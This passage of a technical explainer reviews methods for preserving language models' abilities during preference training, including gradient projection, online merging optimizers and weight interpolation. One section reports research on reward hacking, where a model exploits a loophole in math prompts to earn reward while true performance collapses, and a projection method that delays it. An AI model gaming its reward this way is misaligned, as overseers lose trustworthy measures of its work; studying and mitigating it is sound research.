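*CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives priority to the reward gradient. It trains agents to operate phone apps, one group of apps at a time, for seven groups. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, supervised fine-tuning on later groups lowered accuracy on earlier ones by an average of 5.73 percentage points, whereas GRPO with a KL penalty lowered it by 0.62. CGL therefore treats the GRPO gradient as the one that prevents forgetting, and projects the supervised gradient when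 the two conflict. Training uses example actions only when none of the policy's own attempts earns the full reward, and gives them less weight as the policy becomes more certain.

The full method reduced forgetting to 0.02 points and raised the accuracy of individual actions from 81.5% with GRPO to 82.3%. Adding a supervised gradient of constant weight to GRPO, without projection, left forgetting at 0.57 points. The gains are small, but they also appeared with two other orders of the app groups. GRPO collapsed without its KL penalty, so this work uses projection in addition to the penalty.

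The reward in these experiments came from checking the agent's action against a correct one. With a learned reward model, giving the reward priority, as CGL does, would be risky because a flawed reward would override the supervised examples whenever the two disagreed.

### Protecting a subspace of general abilities

A single supervised gradient averages over many abilities, and a gain in one can hide a loss in another. Sun and colleagues instead protect several gradients at once, with a method they call OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment). They calculate the gradient of the loss on a small dataset for each ability and convert these gradients into perpendicular directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$ of length one. These span the subspace to protect. From each safety gradient $g$, they then subtract every component in that subspace:

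$$g'=g-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(g\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

The OGPSA paper proves that this direction improves the safety objective fastest among all directions that leave the protected losses unchanged to first order. Unlike SafeGrad and CGL, OGPSA projects even when the gradients don't conflict. For example, a gradient of (3, 2) has a dot product of +1 with the supervised gradient (−1, 2), so a step along it would improve both objectives. SafeGrad and CGL would leave it unchanged, while OGPSA would change it to (3.2, 1.6), which no longer improves the supervised objective to first order.

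For the main tests, Sun and colleagues used one dataset for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, so $k=2$. The table gives their DPO results. Higher scores are better on all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, start | DPO | DPO with OGPSA | Qwen2.5 7B, start | DPO | DPO with OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (safety) | 56.6 | 97.7 | 85.9 | 44.8 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| WildChat (safety) | 15.8 | 42.8 | 38.4 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 49.4 |
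| IFEval (instructions) | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 1.90 | 0.25 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 1.57 | 3.35 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.8 |

On Llama, OGPSA recovered most of the lost instruction following and kept about 70% of the StrongREJECT gain, whereas mixing in general data kept almost none of that gain. On Qwen, plain DPO did little damage, and OGPSA's clearest benefit was better safety scores.

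The paper's summary figure exaggerates the gain. For DPO with OGPSA on Llama, the figure is 24.9%, the average of the relative changes on ten benchmarks. About 20 of those points come from WildChat and SimpleQA, which had the lowest starting scores. The 61% gain on SimpleQA is a rise from 1.90 to 3.05.

The method protects the abilities its datasets cover. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with only the helpfulness direction, its SimpleQA score fell to 1.94, and with only the truthfulness direction, its IFEval score fell to 61.7. The directions also go out of date as the weights change. Recalculating them every five steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.35, but never recalculating them gave 1.50, slightly worse than DPO without projection.

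A few hundred examples were enough, and results were similar with anywhere from 100 to 200 per direction. In a supervised run, OGPSA increased the training time from 109 to 176 minutes, while mixing in general data increased it to 245. Sun and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the two in sequence, but not online reinforcement learning, where sampling makes the gradients noisier.

### Keeping only trusted directions

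Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, keep only a few directions of the gradient, whereas OGPSA removes only a few. They aim to stop reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task.

They find the directions with a singular value decomposition, which writes the change in a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

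$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i\,v_i^\top$$

In each part, the vector $v_i$ represents a pattern in the layer's input, $u_i$ is the direction in which that pattern changes the output, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ measures the size of the effect. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes evidence that the largest parts account for nearly all the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning and change roughly linearly during training.

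Deng and colleagues compared the largest output direction at steps 20 and 80 of training. In a run without hacking, the similarity between the two was about 0.8, where 1 means no change. In a run with hacking, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it was below 0.1. This comparison does not show whether the shift causes hacking or results from it.

Their method, trusted-direction projection, begins with a short supervised run on clean data. For each weight matrix, they take the $K$ largest output directions of the resulting change as the columns of a matrix $U$. During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient $G$ of that weight matrix with

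$$G'=U\Lambda U^\top G,\qquad \Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_K}$$

With two trusted directions and singular values of 3 and 1, the weights $\alpha_i$ are 0.75 and 0.25. If one column of the gradient has a component of 4 along each trusted direction and 10 outside them, the update shrinks the two trusted components to 3 and 1 and drops the 10. With $K=1$ this is an ordinary projection, and with larger $K$ it also shrinks the components it keeps.

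The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 24,379 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that the model could exploit to earn the reward. They measured true performance on versions without the loophole. In ordinary training, the reward rose to about 0.9 within 50 steps as the model learned to exploit the loophole. With $K$ at 5 or 10, the model did not start hacking the reward in the first 200 steps. With $K=1$, the reward had not reached 0.9 after 400 steps.

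| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, $K=1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, $K=5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, $K=10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

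Gradient regularisation had worked well in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, but here it only slowed the collapse. If the stated batch size counts sampled answers, as is usual in GRPO code, an epoch lasts about 95 steps. The two-epoch scores would then come from around step 190, too early to show what happened to true performance at $K=5$ and $K=10$ later. All the runs used a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), so the results do not show whether a stronger one would have prevented the hacking. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and their workshop paper covers only one model and one kind of loophole.

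The method depends on a trustworthy clean run. Here the researchers knew the loophole and could avoid it in the clean data. The flaws of a learned reward model are usually unknown, and the supervised examples may share them. If the examples are needlessly long, the trusted directions may include one that lengthens answers. The projection will then let a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores push the policy towards longer answers.

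Even a clean run restricts the direction of the output changes but not the inputs that trigger them. The policy could still learn to produce a trusted kind of change in response to the loophole, which may be why the method delays hacking at higher $K$ but does not prevent it.

The opposite risk is that the clean run misses a direction the policy needs. If the reward gradient is (3, −1) and the only trusted direction is (0, 1), the projection keeps (0, −1) and loses 90% of the immediate gain in reward. If the gradient is perpendicular to the trusted direction, the policy learns nothing. A larger $K$ reduces this risk but allows more shortcuts, although $K=10$ reached the highest peak. Deng and colleagues report early positive results from updating the trusted directions during training, but as with a moving reference, the updates could absorb the drift the method is meant to prevent.

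### Choosing how to combine them

| Method | Data needed | Extra memory | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A broad sample of the text to preserve | Almost none, since both gradients can share a buffer | A forward and backward pass on the examples at every step |
| Conditional projection | A small set of examples that deserve priority | A second gradient, as large as the model | The same passes, plus a dot product |
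| Protected subspace (OGPSA) | 100 to 200 examples per ability | One vector as large as the model per ability | Extra backward passes at each refresh |
| Trusted subspace | Clean examples for a short supervised run | A few short vectors per weight matrix | The clean run, then small matrix products |

A developer with plenty of representative text and time for the extra passes should start with a weighted sum. It is the simplest option, and PPO-ptx, which uses it, is the only method compared here that its developers tested with a reward model trained on human comparisons. The developer has to choose the weight with a sweep, as with $\beta$, because too much general data can cancel the preference training.

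Before using conditional projection, it helps to record the cosine between the two gradients during an ordinary run. If the cosine is rarely negative, projection will change almost nothing. If it is often negative and the supervised examples represent abilities that the model must keep, it is better to project the reward gradient than the supervised one.

If there is enough memory, a protected subspace is the better choice when only a few hundred examples are available or when repeated passes over general data would take too long. Each protected direction takes 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. A trusted subspace needs far less memory, but it makes sense only when the developer knows the shortcut well enough to produce a run without it.

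## Merging each update with the SFT weight change

Projecting gradients requires fresh gradients on supervised examples throughout training. Online merging instead uses the SFT delta $\tau=\theta_{\text{sft}}-\theta_{\text{base}}$, which the developer already has. Lu and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, introduced online merging in May 2024 as a change to the optimiser, the part of training that converts gradients into weight changes. The method therefore works with any loss, although most of their experiments use DPO.

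### From one merge to a merge at every step

Model merging combines models that started from the same base model. It usually works on the changes to the weights. If the trained policy has weights $\theta_{\text{policy}}$, merging it with the SFT model gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+S(\theta_{\text{policy}}-\theta_{\text{base}})\oplus S(\tau)$$

$S$ sets many entries of a weight change to zero, and $\oplus$ stands for some rule for combining the remaining entries. In early experiments by Lu and colleagues, merging once after training restored lost abilities but lowered preference scores. They reasoned that a single merge can only trade off two finished models, while merging at every step could steer training towards a model better than both.

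Let $\Delta_t$ be the step that an ordinary optimiser would take at time $t$. Merging after that step gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_{\text{base}}+S(\theta_t-\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta_t)\oplus S(\tau)$$

Lu and colleagues found this unstable and hard to bring to convergence. It also requires a stored copy of the base weights. They therefore took the accumulated change, $\theta_t-\theta_{\text{base}}$, out of the merge and merged only the new step:

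$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+S(\Delta_t)\oplus S(\tau)$$

They justify this relaxation on the grounds that the earlier steps already went through a merge with $\tau$. A likely cause of the instability is $S$. If $S$ keeps 1% of the entries and $\tau$ has a small weight, the original version returns about 99% of the weights almost to their base values at every step, which undoes most of the supervised fine-tuning.

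### A constant push

The relaxation also changes what kind of anchor this is, a point that Lu and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose $S$ keeps every entry and $\oplus$ is a weighted sum, with weight $\alpha$ on the SFT delta. The original and relaxed versions then become

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_t+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{sft}}-\theta_t)\qquad\text{(original)}$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_t+\alpha\,\tau\qquad\text{(relaxed)}$$

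The original version moves the policy's weights back towards the SFT weights, and moves them more the further away they are. The relaxed version adds the same change at every step, regardless of the policy's current weights. For example, if a weight was 0 in the base model and 1 in the SFT model, and is now 1.2, the original version lowers it by $0.2\alpha$, while the relaxed version raises it by $\alpha$, which takes it further from the SFT model.

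A KL penalty behaves like the original version, because its gradient starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model. The relaxed online merging update pushes at full strength from the first step, when the policy still equals the SFT model and needs no correction. Without a reward gradient, a KL-penalised policy would stay at the SFT model, while $N$ steps of the relaxed update would carry it to $\theta_{\text{sft}}+N\alpha\tau$, which is past the SFT model on the line from the base model.

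Unlike a KL penalty, this push does not depend on the training prompts, so it also reinforces weight changes that support abilities those prompts never use, which may be an advantage. But it does not limit how far the policy can move from the SFT model, and it does not counteract drift at right angles to $\tau$.

### DARE and TIES

Lu and colleagues took their choices of $S$ and $\oplus$ from two existing merging methods. The first is DARE ("drop and rescale"), which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) developed in *Language Models are Super Mario* for combining fine-tuned models. DARE keeps each entry of a weight change with probability $p$, sets the others to zero, and multiplies the kept entries by $1/p$. This leaves each entry's expected value unchanged, and the random errors largely cancel because each output of a layer sums over many weights.

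Supervised fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002, and Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of these changes without a significant loss of performance. They could even drop 99% in a 70-billion-parameter mathematics model, though not in its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The rescaling is essential. After 90% of the changes were dropped from the 7-billion-parameter version, its internal vectors had a cosine similarity to the original ones of above 0.95 with rescaling, but only about 0.68 without it. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) shows with a related derivation that the loss stays approximately the same under DARE, and also finds that dropping without rescaling does worse.

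The second method, from *TIES-Merging* (2023), drops the smallest entries instead of random ones. On average over eleven tasks, keeping only the largest 20% of the entries in each weight change performed about as well as keeping them all. One model's change may still raise a weight that another's lowers. TIES adds up the positive and negative changes to that weight separately, picks the sign with the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign.

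### The algorithm

The two optimisers, OnDARE and OnTIES, are both modifications of Adam:

1. Before training, compute $\tau=\theta_{\text{sft}}-\theta_{\text{base}}$, store it, and delete the base model.
2. At each step, compute the gradient $g_t$ of the DPO loss or whichever loss is in use.
3. Update Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square, $m_t=b_1m_{t-1}+(1-b_1)\,g_t$ and $v_t=b_2v_{t-1}+(1-b_2)\,g_t^2$.
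4. Form the ordinary Adam step with learning rate $\eta$, $\Delta_t=-\eta\,m_t/\sqrt{v_t+\epsilon}$.
5. Sparsify $\Delta_t$ and $\tau$ separately, keeping a share $p$ of each. OnDARE keeps random entries, and OnTIES keeps the largest.
6. Multiply what remains of $\Delta_t$ by $1-\alpha$ and what remains of $\tau$ by $\alpha$.
7. Combine the two and add the result to the weights. OnDARE adds them entry by entry. OnTIES adds two entries if they have the same sign and otherwise keeps only the larger one.

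Neither optimiser rescales the surviving entries, because Lu and colleagues found that rescaling made training numerically less stable over many steps. At $p=0.0005$, rescaling would multiply each surviving entry by 2,000.

The table shows one step for four weights, with $p=0.75$ and values in millionths. Here $\alpha$ is 0.001, far above any value that worked in practice, to make the SFT delta visible. The factor $1-\alpha$ is rounded to 1. The four weights have SFT deltas of 0.002, 0.0015, −0.001 and 0.0005.

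| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam step $\Delta_t$ | 5 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Push $\alpha\tau$ | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| OnDARE, Adam entries after one random draw | 0 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| OnDARE, push entries after another draw | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OnDARE update | 2 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| OnTIES, three largest Adam entries | 5 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| OnTIES, three largest push entries | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
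| OnTIES update | 7 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

OnDARE would give a different update with different random draws. Averaged over many draws, its update is 0.75 times the full sum of the first two rows, so dropping shortens the average step without changing its direction. OnTIES gives the same update every time. For weight 2, it discards the push because the Adam step has the opposite sign and is larger.

With realistic values, the sign rule in OnTIES has almost no effect. An Adam step changes a weight by up to about the learning rate, say $10^{-6}$. With $\alpha=5\times10^{-7}$ and an SFT delta of 0.002, the push is $10^{-9}$, a thousand times smaller. When the two have opposite signs, the Adam step will nearly always be larger, so the rule drops the push, which makes little difference. Because $\tau$ never changes, OnTIES also selects the same entries of it every time, and its push builds up on a fixed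 subset of the weights, whereas OnDARE spreads the push over all of them.

### How much of each step training can lose

Lu and colleagues varied the reserve rate $p$ from 1 to 0.00001 on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. Both optimisers remained robust down to 0.0005, where they discard 99.95% of every Adam step. Below that, OnTIES was more sensitive, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the bias from always keeping the largest entries.

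Stable scores at such low rates are weaker evidence than they seem. With about 61,000 preference pairs and a batch size of 128, an epoch has 477 steps. At $p=0.0005$, each weight receives an average of 0.24 Adam updates per epoch, and with random dropping about 79% of the weights receive none. A policy whose weights hardly change will score much like the SFT model, which here already scores close to a normally trained policy. Ordinary training with AdamW, the standard version of Adam, left the benchmark average at 41.8 and raised the MT-Bench score, which GPT-4 grades out of ten, only from 4.37 to 4.59.

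Dropping without rescaling also acts like a lower learning rate. At $p=0.01$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the weights move on average as far as they would at $10^{-8}$ with nothing dropped. The lowest learning rate in the AdamW search was $10^{-7}$, so some of the apparent anchoring could be slow training. Slow training can't explain all of it if the optimiser works as described, because in the main comparison OnDARE raised this model's MT-Bench score to 4.83, well above both the SFT model and AdamW. An AdamW run that ends equally far from the SFT weights would be a useful control.

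### The merging weight

The merging weight $\alpha$ is meant to set the strength of the anchor. Lu and colleagues tested seven values with OnDARE on the 1.8-billion-parameter model. The second column of the table, which is not from their paper, is $\alpha$ multiplied by the 477 steps in one epoch. This is the largest share of the SFT delta that the push can add in that epoch.

| $\alpha$ | Largest total push per epoch, % of $\tau$ | Benchmark average | MT-Bench |
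|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 4.8 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 2.4 | 37.2 | 3.13 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.48 | 40.1 | 4.37 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.24 | 41.8 | 4.66 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.048 | 41.6 | 4.76 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.024 | 40.1 | 4.79 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.0048 | 39.2 | 4.85 |

The benchmark average peaks at $5\times10^{-6}$, although the paper's text gives the peak as $5\times10^{-7}$. MT-Bench scores fall as $\alpha$ grows, and the paper defines a larger $\alpha$ as stronger regularisation. Its text wrongly states that the scores rise with $\alpha$ because there is less regularisation. The results show the usual trade-off, in which a stronger anchor lowers the preference score but, up to a point, protects more abilities.

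### Whether so small a push can do this

The second column makes the other two hard to explain. At $\alpha=5\times10^{-7}$, the push adds at most 0.00024 of the SFT delta in an epoch if the optimiser keeps every entry of $\tau$. With random dropping, the average total is smaller by a factor of $p$.

*Online Merging Optimizers*, the code repository for the paper by Lu, Yu and colleagues, includes a script that trains for two epochs with $\alpha=10^{-7}$, $p=0.01$ and no rescaling. At a batch size of 128, the average push over the whole run comes to about one millionth of the SFT delta.

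Rounding could remove even that small push. Near 0.01, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $9\times10^{-10}$ apart, and adding less than half that gap changes nothing. With $\alpha=10^{-7}$ and an SFT delta of 0.002, the push is $2\times10^{-10}$. At $p=0.01$, the optimiser drops the Adam step for such a weight 99% of the time, and the push alone then leaves the weight unchanged. Smaller weights have finer spacing, so the push could still change them.

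The collapse at the top of the table is equally puzzling. An MT-Bench score of 1.00 is the lowest possible, yet the push can add no more than 4.8% of the SFT delta per epoch. Adding so little of a model's own SFT delta should hardly be noticeable, because much larger additions are harmless in ordinary merging. Yu and colleagues added the weight changes of a mathematics model to those of an instruction-following model, each with a weight of 0.5 or 1. The merged model scored 67.0% on AlpacaEval, against 67.2% for the instruction model alone, and 66.3% on school mathematics, against 64.2% for the mathematics model alone.

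More training steps would better explain the collapse. The released script puts one preference pair on each of eight GPUs, so its batch size is 8 and two epochs take about 15,000 steps. If the optimiser kept every entry of $\tau$, $\alpha=10^{-4}$ would add about 1.5 times the SFT delta over those steps, which might well ruin a model. But Lu and colleagues state that they used a batch size of 128 in all main and ablation experiments. Even with 15,000 steps, the script's reserve rate of 0.01 would reduce the total to about 1.5% of the SFT delta.

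The experiments may also have applied the push differently from the printed algorithm. The abstract describes merging *gradients* with the SFT delta, whereas the algorithm merges the finished Adam step. If $\tau$ entered before Adam's division by $\sqrt{v_t+\epsilon}$, its effect could be far larger, because gradients are often tiny and Adam scales them up. The paper's results do not show which of these explanations is correct.

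At the low end of the table, raising $\alpha$ from $10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ adds at most 0.25% of $\tau$ but coincides with a gain of 2.6 benchmark points. Learning rate may account for part of this gain, because Lu and colleagues searched four learning rates for every ablation and the rows may not share the same one.

Users of the method can measure the size of the push directly by recording the projection of $\theta_t-\theta_{\text{sft}}$ onto $\tau$ during training and comparing it with the same projection from a run at $\alpha=0$. If the two curves coincide, the SFT delta has no effect.

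### Direction or dropping

At $\alpha=0$, the SFT delta disappears and OnDARE only drops random entries. Lu and colleagues describe this case as equivalent to ChildTuning, an earlier method that applies random dropout to gradients. In their main comparison, which used the same drop rates for both methods, OnDARE beat ChildTuning by 0.2, 1.2 and 1.1 points on the benchmark average for Qwen1.5-1.8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and by 0.21, 0.23 and 0.05 on MT-Bench. MT-Bench scores vary by about 0.05 when the same answers are graded repeatedly, so the MT-Bench leads on the two Qwen models exceed that noise.

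This is the best evidence that the SFT direction matters, but the two methods differ in more than direction. ChildTuning masks the gradient before Adam averages it, so an entry that gets through continues to move its weight for several steps. OnDARE masks the finished step, so the dropped part is lost. OnDARE also has an extra setting to tune, $\alpha$, which gives it more chances to score well on the same benchmarks.

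The row at $\alpha=10^{-7}$ is closer to a test of dropping alone, because its push is negligible by the printed formula. It has the highest MT-Bench score in the table, 4.85, and a benchmark average 2.6 points below that of AdamW. If we take these scores at face value, dropping raised the preference score but did not protect the other abilities, which the SFT direction then recovered at larger $\alpha$. That would support the mechanism Lu and colleagues propose, if the push were large enough to have any effect.

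Two more runs would distinguish between the explanations. One would set $\alpha=0$ in OnDARE and change nothing else. The other would replace $\tau$ with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector worked as well as $\tau$, the benefit would come from noise or from the smaller steps, and the SFT delta would not be needed.

### Merging every K steps

Lu and colleagues also tried merging less often. Their step-K version takes ordinary Adam steps and adds up the changes. At every K-th step, it returns to the weights saved at the last merge, sparsifies the accumulated change, combines it with the SFT delta and applies the result. Setting K to 1 gives online merging, and setting it to the length of the run gives a single merge at the end, which Lu and colleagues treat as offline merging.

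They tested K at 5, 10, 50, 100 and 200 on the 1.8-billion-parameter model. As K grew, the MT-Bench score fell significantly for both optimisers and approached AdamW's, while the benchmark average fell less. They conclude that frequent merging matters more for increasing reward than for preventing forgetting.

This result seems to conflict with the idea that the SFT direction protects abilities. At a fixed $\alpha$, merging every 200 steps divides the total push in that direction by 200, so the benchmark average should have dropped most there. K also changes how much ordinary training remains in the final model. In a run of 477 steps with K at 200, the last merge comes at step 400, and the final model keeps the remaining 77 Adam steps in full. That alone would bring the result closer to AdamW.

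### Other losses and a weak KL penalty

Lu and colleagues also tried the optimisers with the IPO and KTO losses on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. The SFT model averaged 57.3 across the benchmarks and scored 6.97 on MT-Bench.

| Loss | Optimiser | Benchmark average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | AdamW | 58.1 | 7.06 |
| IPO | OnDARE | 57.0 | 7.09 |
| IPO | OnTIES | 57.3 | 7.34 |
| KTO | AdamW | 58.3 | 7.18 |
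| KTO | OnDARE | 58.6 | 7.46 |
| KTO | OnTIES | 59.3 | 7.42 |

With KTO, both optimisers improved both scores. With IPO, both optimisers lowered the benchmark average. OnDARE brought it slightly below the SFT model's and gained only 0.03 on MT-Bench, which is within the grading noise. The benefit therefore may not carry over to a different loss.

In another test on the same model, Lu and colleagues weakened the KL penalty by lowering $\beta$ in the DPO loss. At $\beta=0.1$, OnTIES and AdamW performed about equally. At lower values, OnTIES had a significantly higher benchmark average. At $\beta=0.001$, its MT-Bench score stayed above 6.9, while AdamW's fell to 6.25.

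OnTIES prevented most of the damage from a nearly absent KL penalty, although its MT-Bench score was then only about equal to the SFT model's. Lu and colleagues present the two anchors as complementary. Their experiment supports keeping the KL penalty, since online merging with a very small $\beta$ gave no clear gain over skipping RLHF. It does not show that the SFT delta provided the protection. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move a long way, and an optimiser that discards most of every step will limit that movement whatever direction it adds. A ChildTuning run or a lower learning rate at $\beta=0.001$ would have tested whether the SFT delta mattered.

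### Memory, LoRA and setting up a run

Online merging adds no forward or backward passes. Its main overhead is storing the SFT delta, which must be available at every step, even in offline DPO runs that don't keep the reference model in memory. OnTIES also has to find the largest entries of each Adam step. The entries it selects from $\tau$ never change, so the code could compute that selection once.

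The method works with LoRA only if the supervised stage also used it. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices, and the delta of a fully fine-tuned SFT model has no entries that correspond to those matrices. Lu and colleagues suggest GaLore for developers who need to save memory, because it compresses the gradients but still updates the full weights.

The developer must also have the exact base model that the SFT model started from. Yu and colleagues tested DARE with the wrong base by taking a coding model fine-tuned from Code Llama and calculating its delta from Llama 2, which Code Llama was itself built on. Many entries were then above 0.01, and dropping just 10% of the delta's entries cut the model's score on the HumanEval programming test from 63.4% to zero. The developer will catch this mistake by checking the size of the entries in $\tau$. For an instruction-tuned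 model such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Lu and colleagues used as a reference, the delta includes all training after pretraining, not just supervised fine-tuning.

The released code supports FSDP, PyTorch's system for splitting a model across GPUs, but not the DeepSpeed library. The code matches each weight to its delta by name, so FSDP has to run with `fsdp_use_orig_params` set to true. The repository's sample function imports the optimisers under one set of names but calls them by another, so it needs correcting before it will run.

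Lu and colleagues recommend starting the search for $\alpha$ at $10^{-7}$ and increasing it. The learning rate needs a separate search at each reserve rate, because dropping part of each update shortens the steps. The search for $\alpha$ should also include a run with $\alpha=0$, which takes no more compute than a run with any other value.

### Use in Qwen models and later work

Soon after the paper appeared, Alibaba released models trained with the optimiser. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes two stages of preference training, both using DPO, first on a fixed set of pairs and then on fresh answers ranked by a reward model. According to the report, the Online Merging Optimizer reduced the alignment tax, but the description of this training doesn't give the optimiser's settings or compare it with AdamW.

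*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) is more specific. The Qwen team trained with the optimiser for one epoch on about 150,000 pairs, at a learning rate of $7\times10^{-7}$. The pairs covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning, and the team used quality checks to decide which answers counted as good. The report mentions the optimiser only for this offline stage. A second stage used GRPO with a learned reward model, where overoptimisation is the greater danger. Like the Qwen2 report, it includes no comparison run without the optimiser, so the quality of the released models is little evidence of how much the optimiser contributed.

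Later Qwen reports leave its current role unclear. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says the flagship models went through four stages of post-training, while the smaller ones learned mainly from larger models' outputs, at a tenth of the GPU time. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) names SAPO as its reinforcement learning algorithm. SAPO is a policy-gradient method, so it determines the gradient but not the optimiser.

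Outside Alibaba, the method appears more often in surveys than in experiments. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites the original paper and lists the method as an effective remedy for the alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also includes it among methods for reducing that tax. Independent replications are hard to find, and one would be especially useful given the doubts about the size of the push.

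Some newer methods use related ideas. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) uses learned weights to merge policies from successive rounds of iterative DPO, rather than merging at every step. *MergOPT* also changes the optimiser's steps, but it adds the kind of weight shifts that merging causes, so that the fine-tuned model will still work after someone merges it with others.

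## Interpolating weights after training

Online merging requires the developer to set the strength of the anchor before training, and changing it takes another run. Weight interpolation leaves the choice until the end. The developer keeps the SFT model and the trained policy and mixes their weights:

$$\theta_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{sft}}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{policy}}$$

At $\eta=0$ this is the SFT model, and at $\eta=1$ it is the policy. The procedure has four steps:

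1. Save the SFT model before preference training and the policy after it.
2. Compute $\theta_\eta$ for several values of $\eta$, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. This needs no training and no GPU.
3. Score each mixture on preference, using a judge that did not supply the reward, and on each ability that matters.
4. Drop the mixtures that lose too much of any ability, keep the one people or the judge prefer most, and confirm the choice on tests that played no part in it.

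Rounding can interfere with step 2. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are about $6\times10^{-5}$ apart, and reinforcement learning may move a weight by only one such gap. If the developer saves the mixture in the same format, that weight rounds to the SFT value when $\eta$ is below 0.5 and to the policy's value when $\eta$ is above 0.5. It is therefore best to mix 32-bit weights and test the exact file that will be deployed.

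### Why a mixture of two models works at all

Averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a useless one. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $x$ as $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1). Swapping the two units changes both pairs of weights to (−1, 1) but leaves the function the same. Averaging the original and swapped networks makes every weight zero, so the resulting network returns zero for every input.

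Two models are linearly mode connected if performance stays high along the straight line between their weights. Ramé and colleagues describe this as an empirical observation about models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuning usually changes these weights too little for the models' units to swap functions. In the Gemma 7B runs, separately trained policies had nearly parallel weight vectors, although their changes from the starting weights were almost perpendicular.

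For small weight changes, a network's logits (its log-probabilities before normalisation) change roughly in proportion to the weights. The mixture then behaves approximately like a geometric average of the two models:

$$\pi_\eta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)^{1-\eta}\,\pi_{\text{policy}}(y\mid x)^{\eta}$$

If the policy is the exact optimum for a KL coefficient $\beta$, it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{sft}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The mixture is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{sft}}\,e^{\eta r/\beta}$, which is the optimum for the stronger penalty $\beta/\eta$. In the three-answer example, mixing at $\eta=1/3$ turns the policy for $\beta=1$ into the policy for $\beta=3$. The mixture keeps about a quarter of the reward gain and a twelfth of the KL.

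In this ideal case, interpolation saves a training run but cannot beat a KL penalty of the right strength. Real policies also drift in directions that do not raise the reward, and interpolation may then do better than the penalty. Suppose the reward has levelled off by the end of training, so that it falls only with the square of the distance from the trained policy, while damage to other abilities grows with the square of the distance from the SFT model. At $\eta=0.8$, the mixture keeps $1-0.2^2=96\%$ of the gain in reward and only $0.8^2=64\%$ of the damage.

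Connectivity fails for most pairs of networks trained from separate random starts, and it becomes less reliable as fine-tuning moves two models further apart. It also applies only to weights on the line segment between the two models. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) extended the line from a base model past its instruction-tuned version in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, was 75.4% when they multiplied the weight change from instruction tuning by 1.1, and 10.3% when they doubled it.

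### The comparison on OpenLLaMA-3B

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) contains the most direct test of interpolation against other anchors. The researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations and then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main algorithm was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those.

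As the reward rose from about 5 to 6.75, the reading comprehension score fell from about 17 to 11 and the French-to-English translation score from about 30 to 5. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues compared interpolation with these alternatives:

| Method | What it does | Settings tried |
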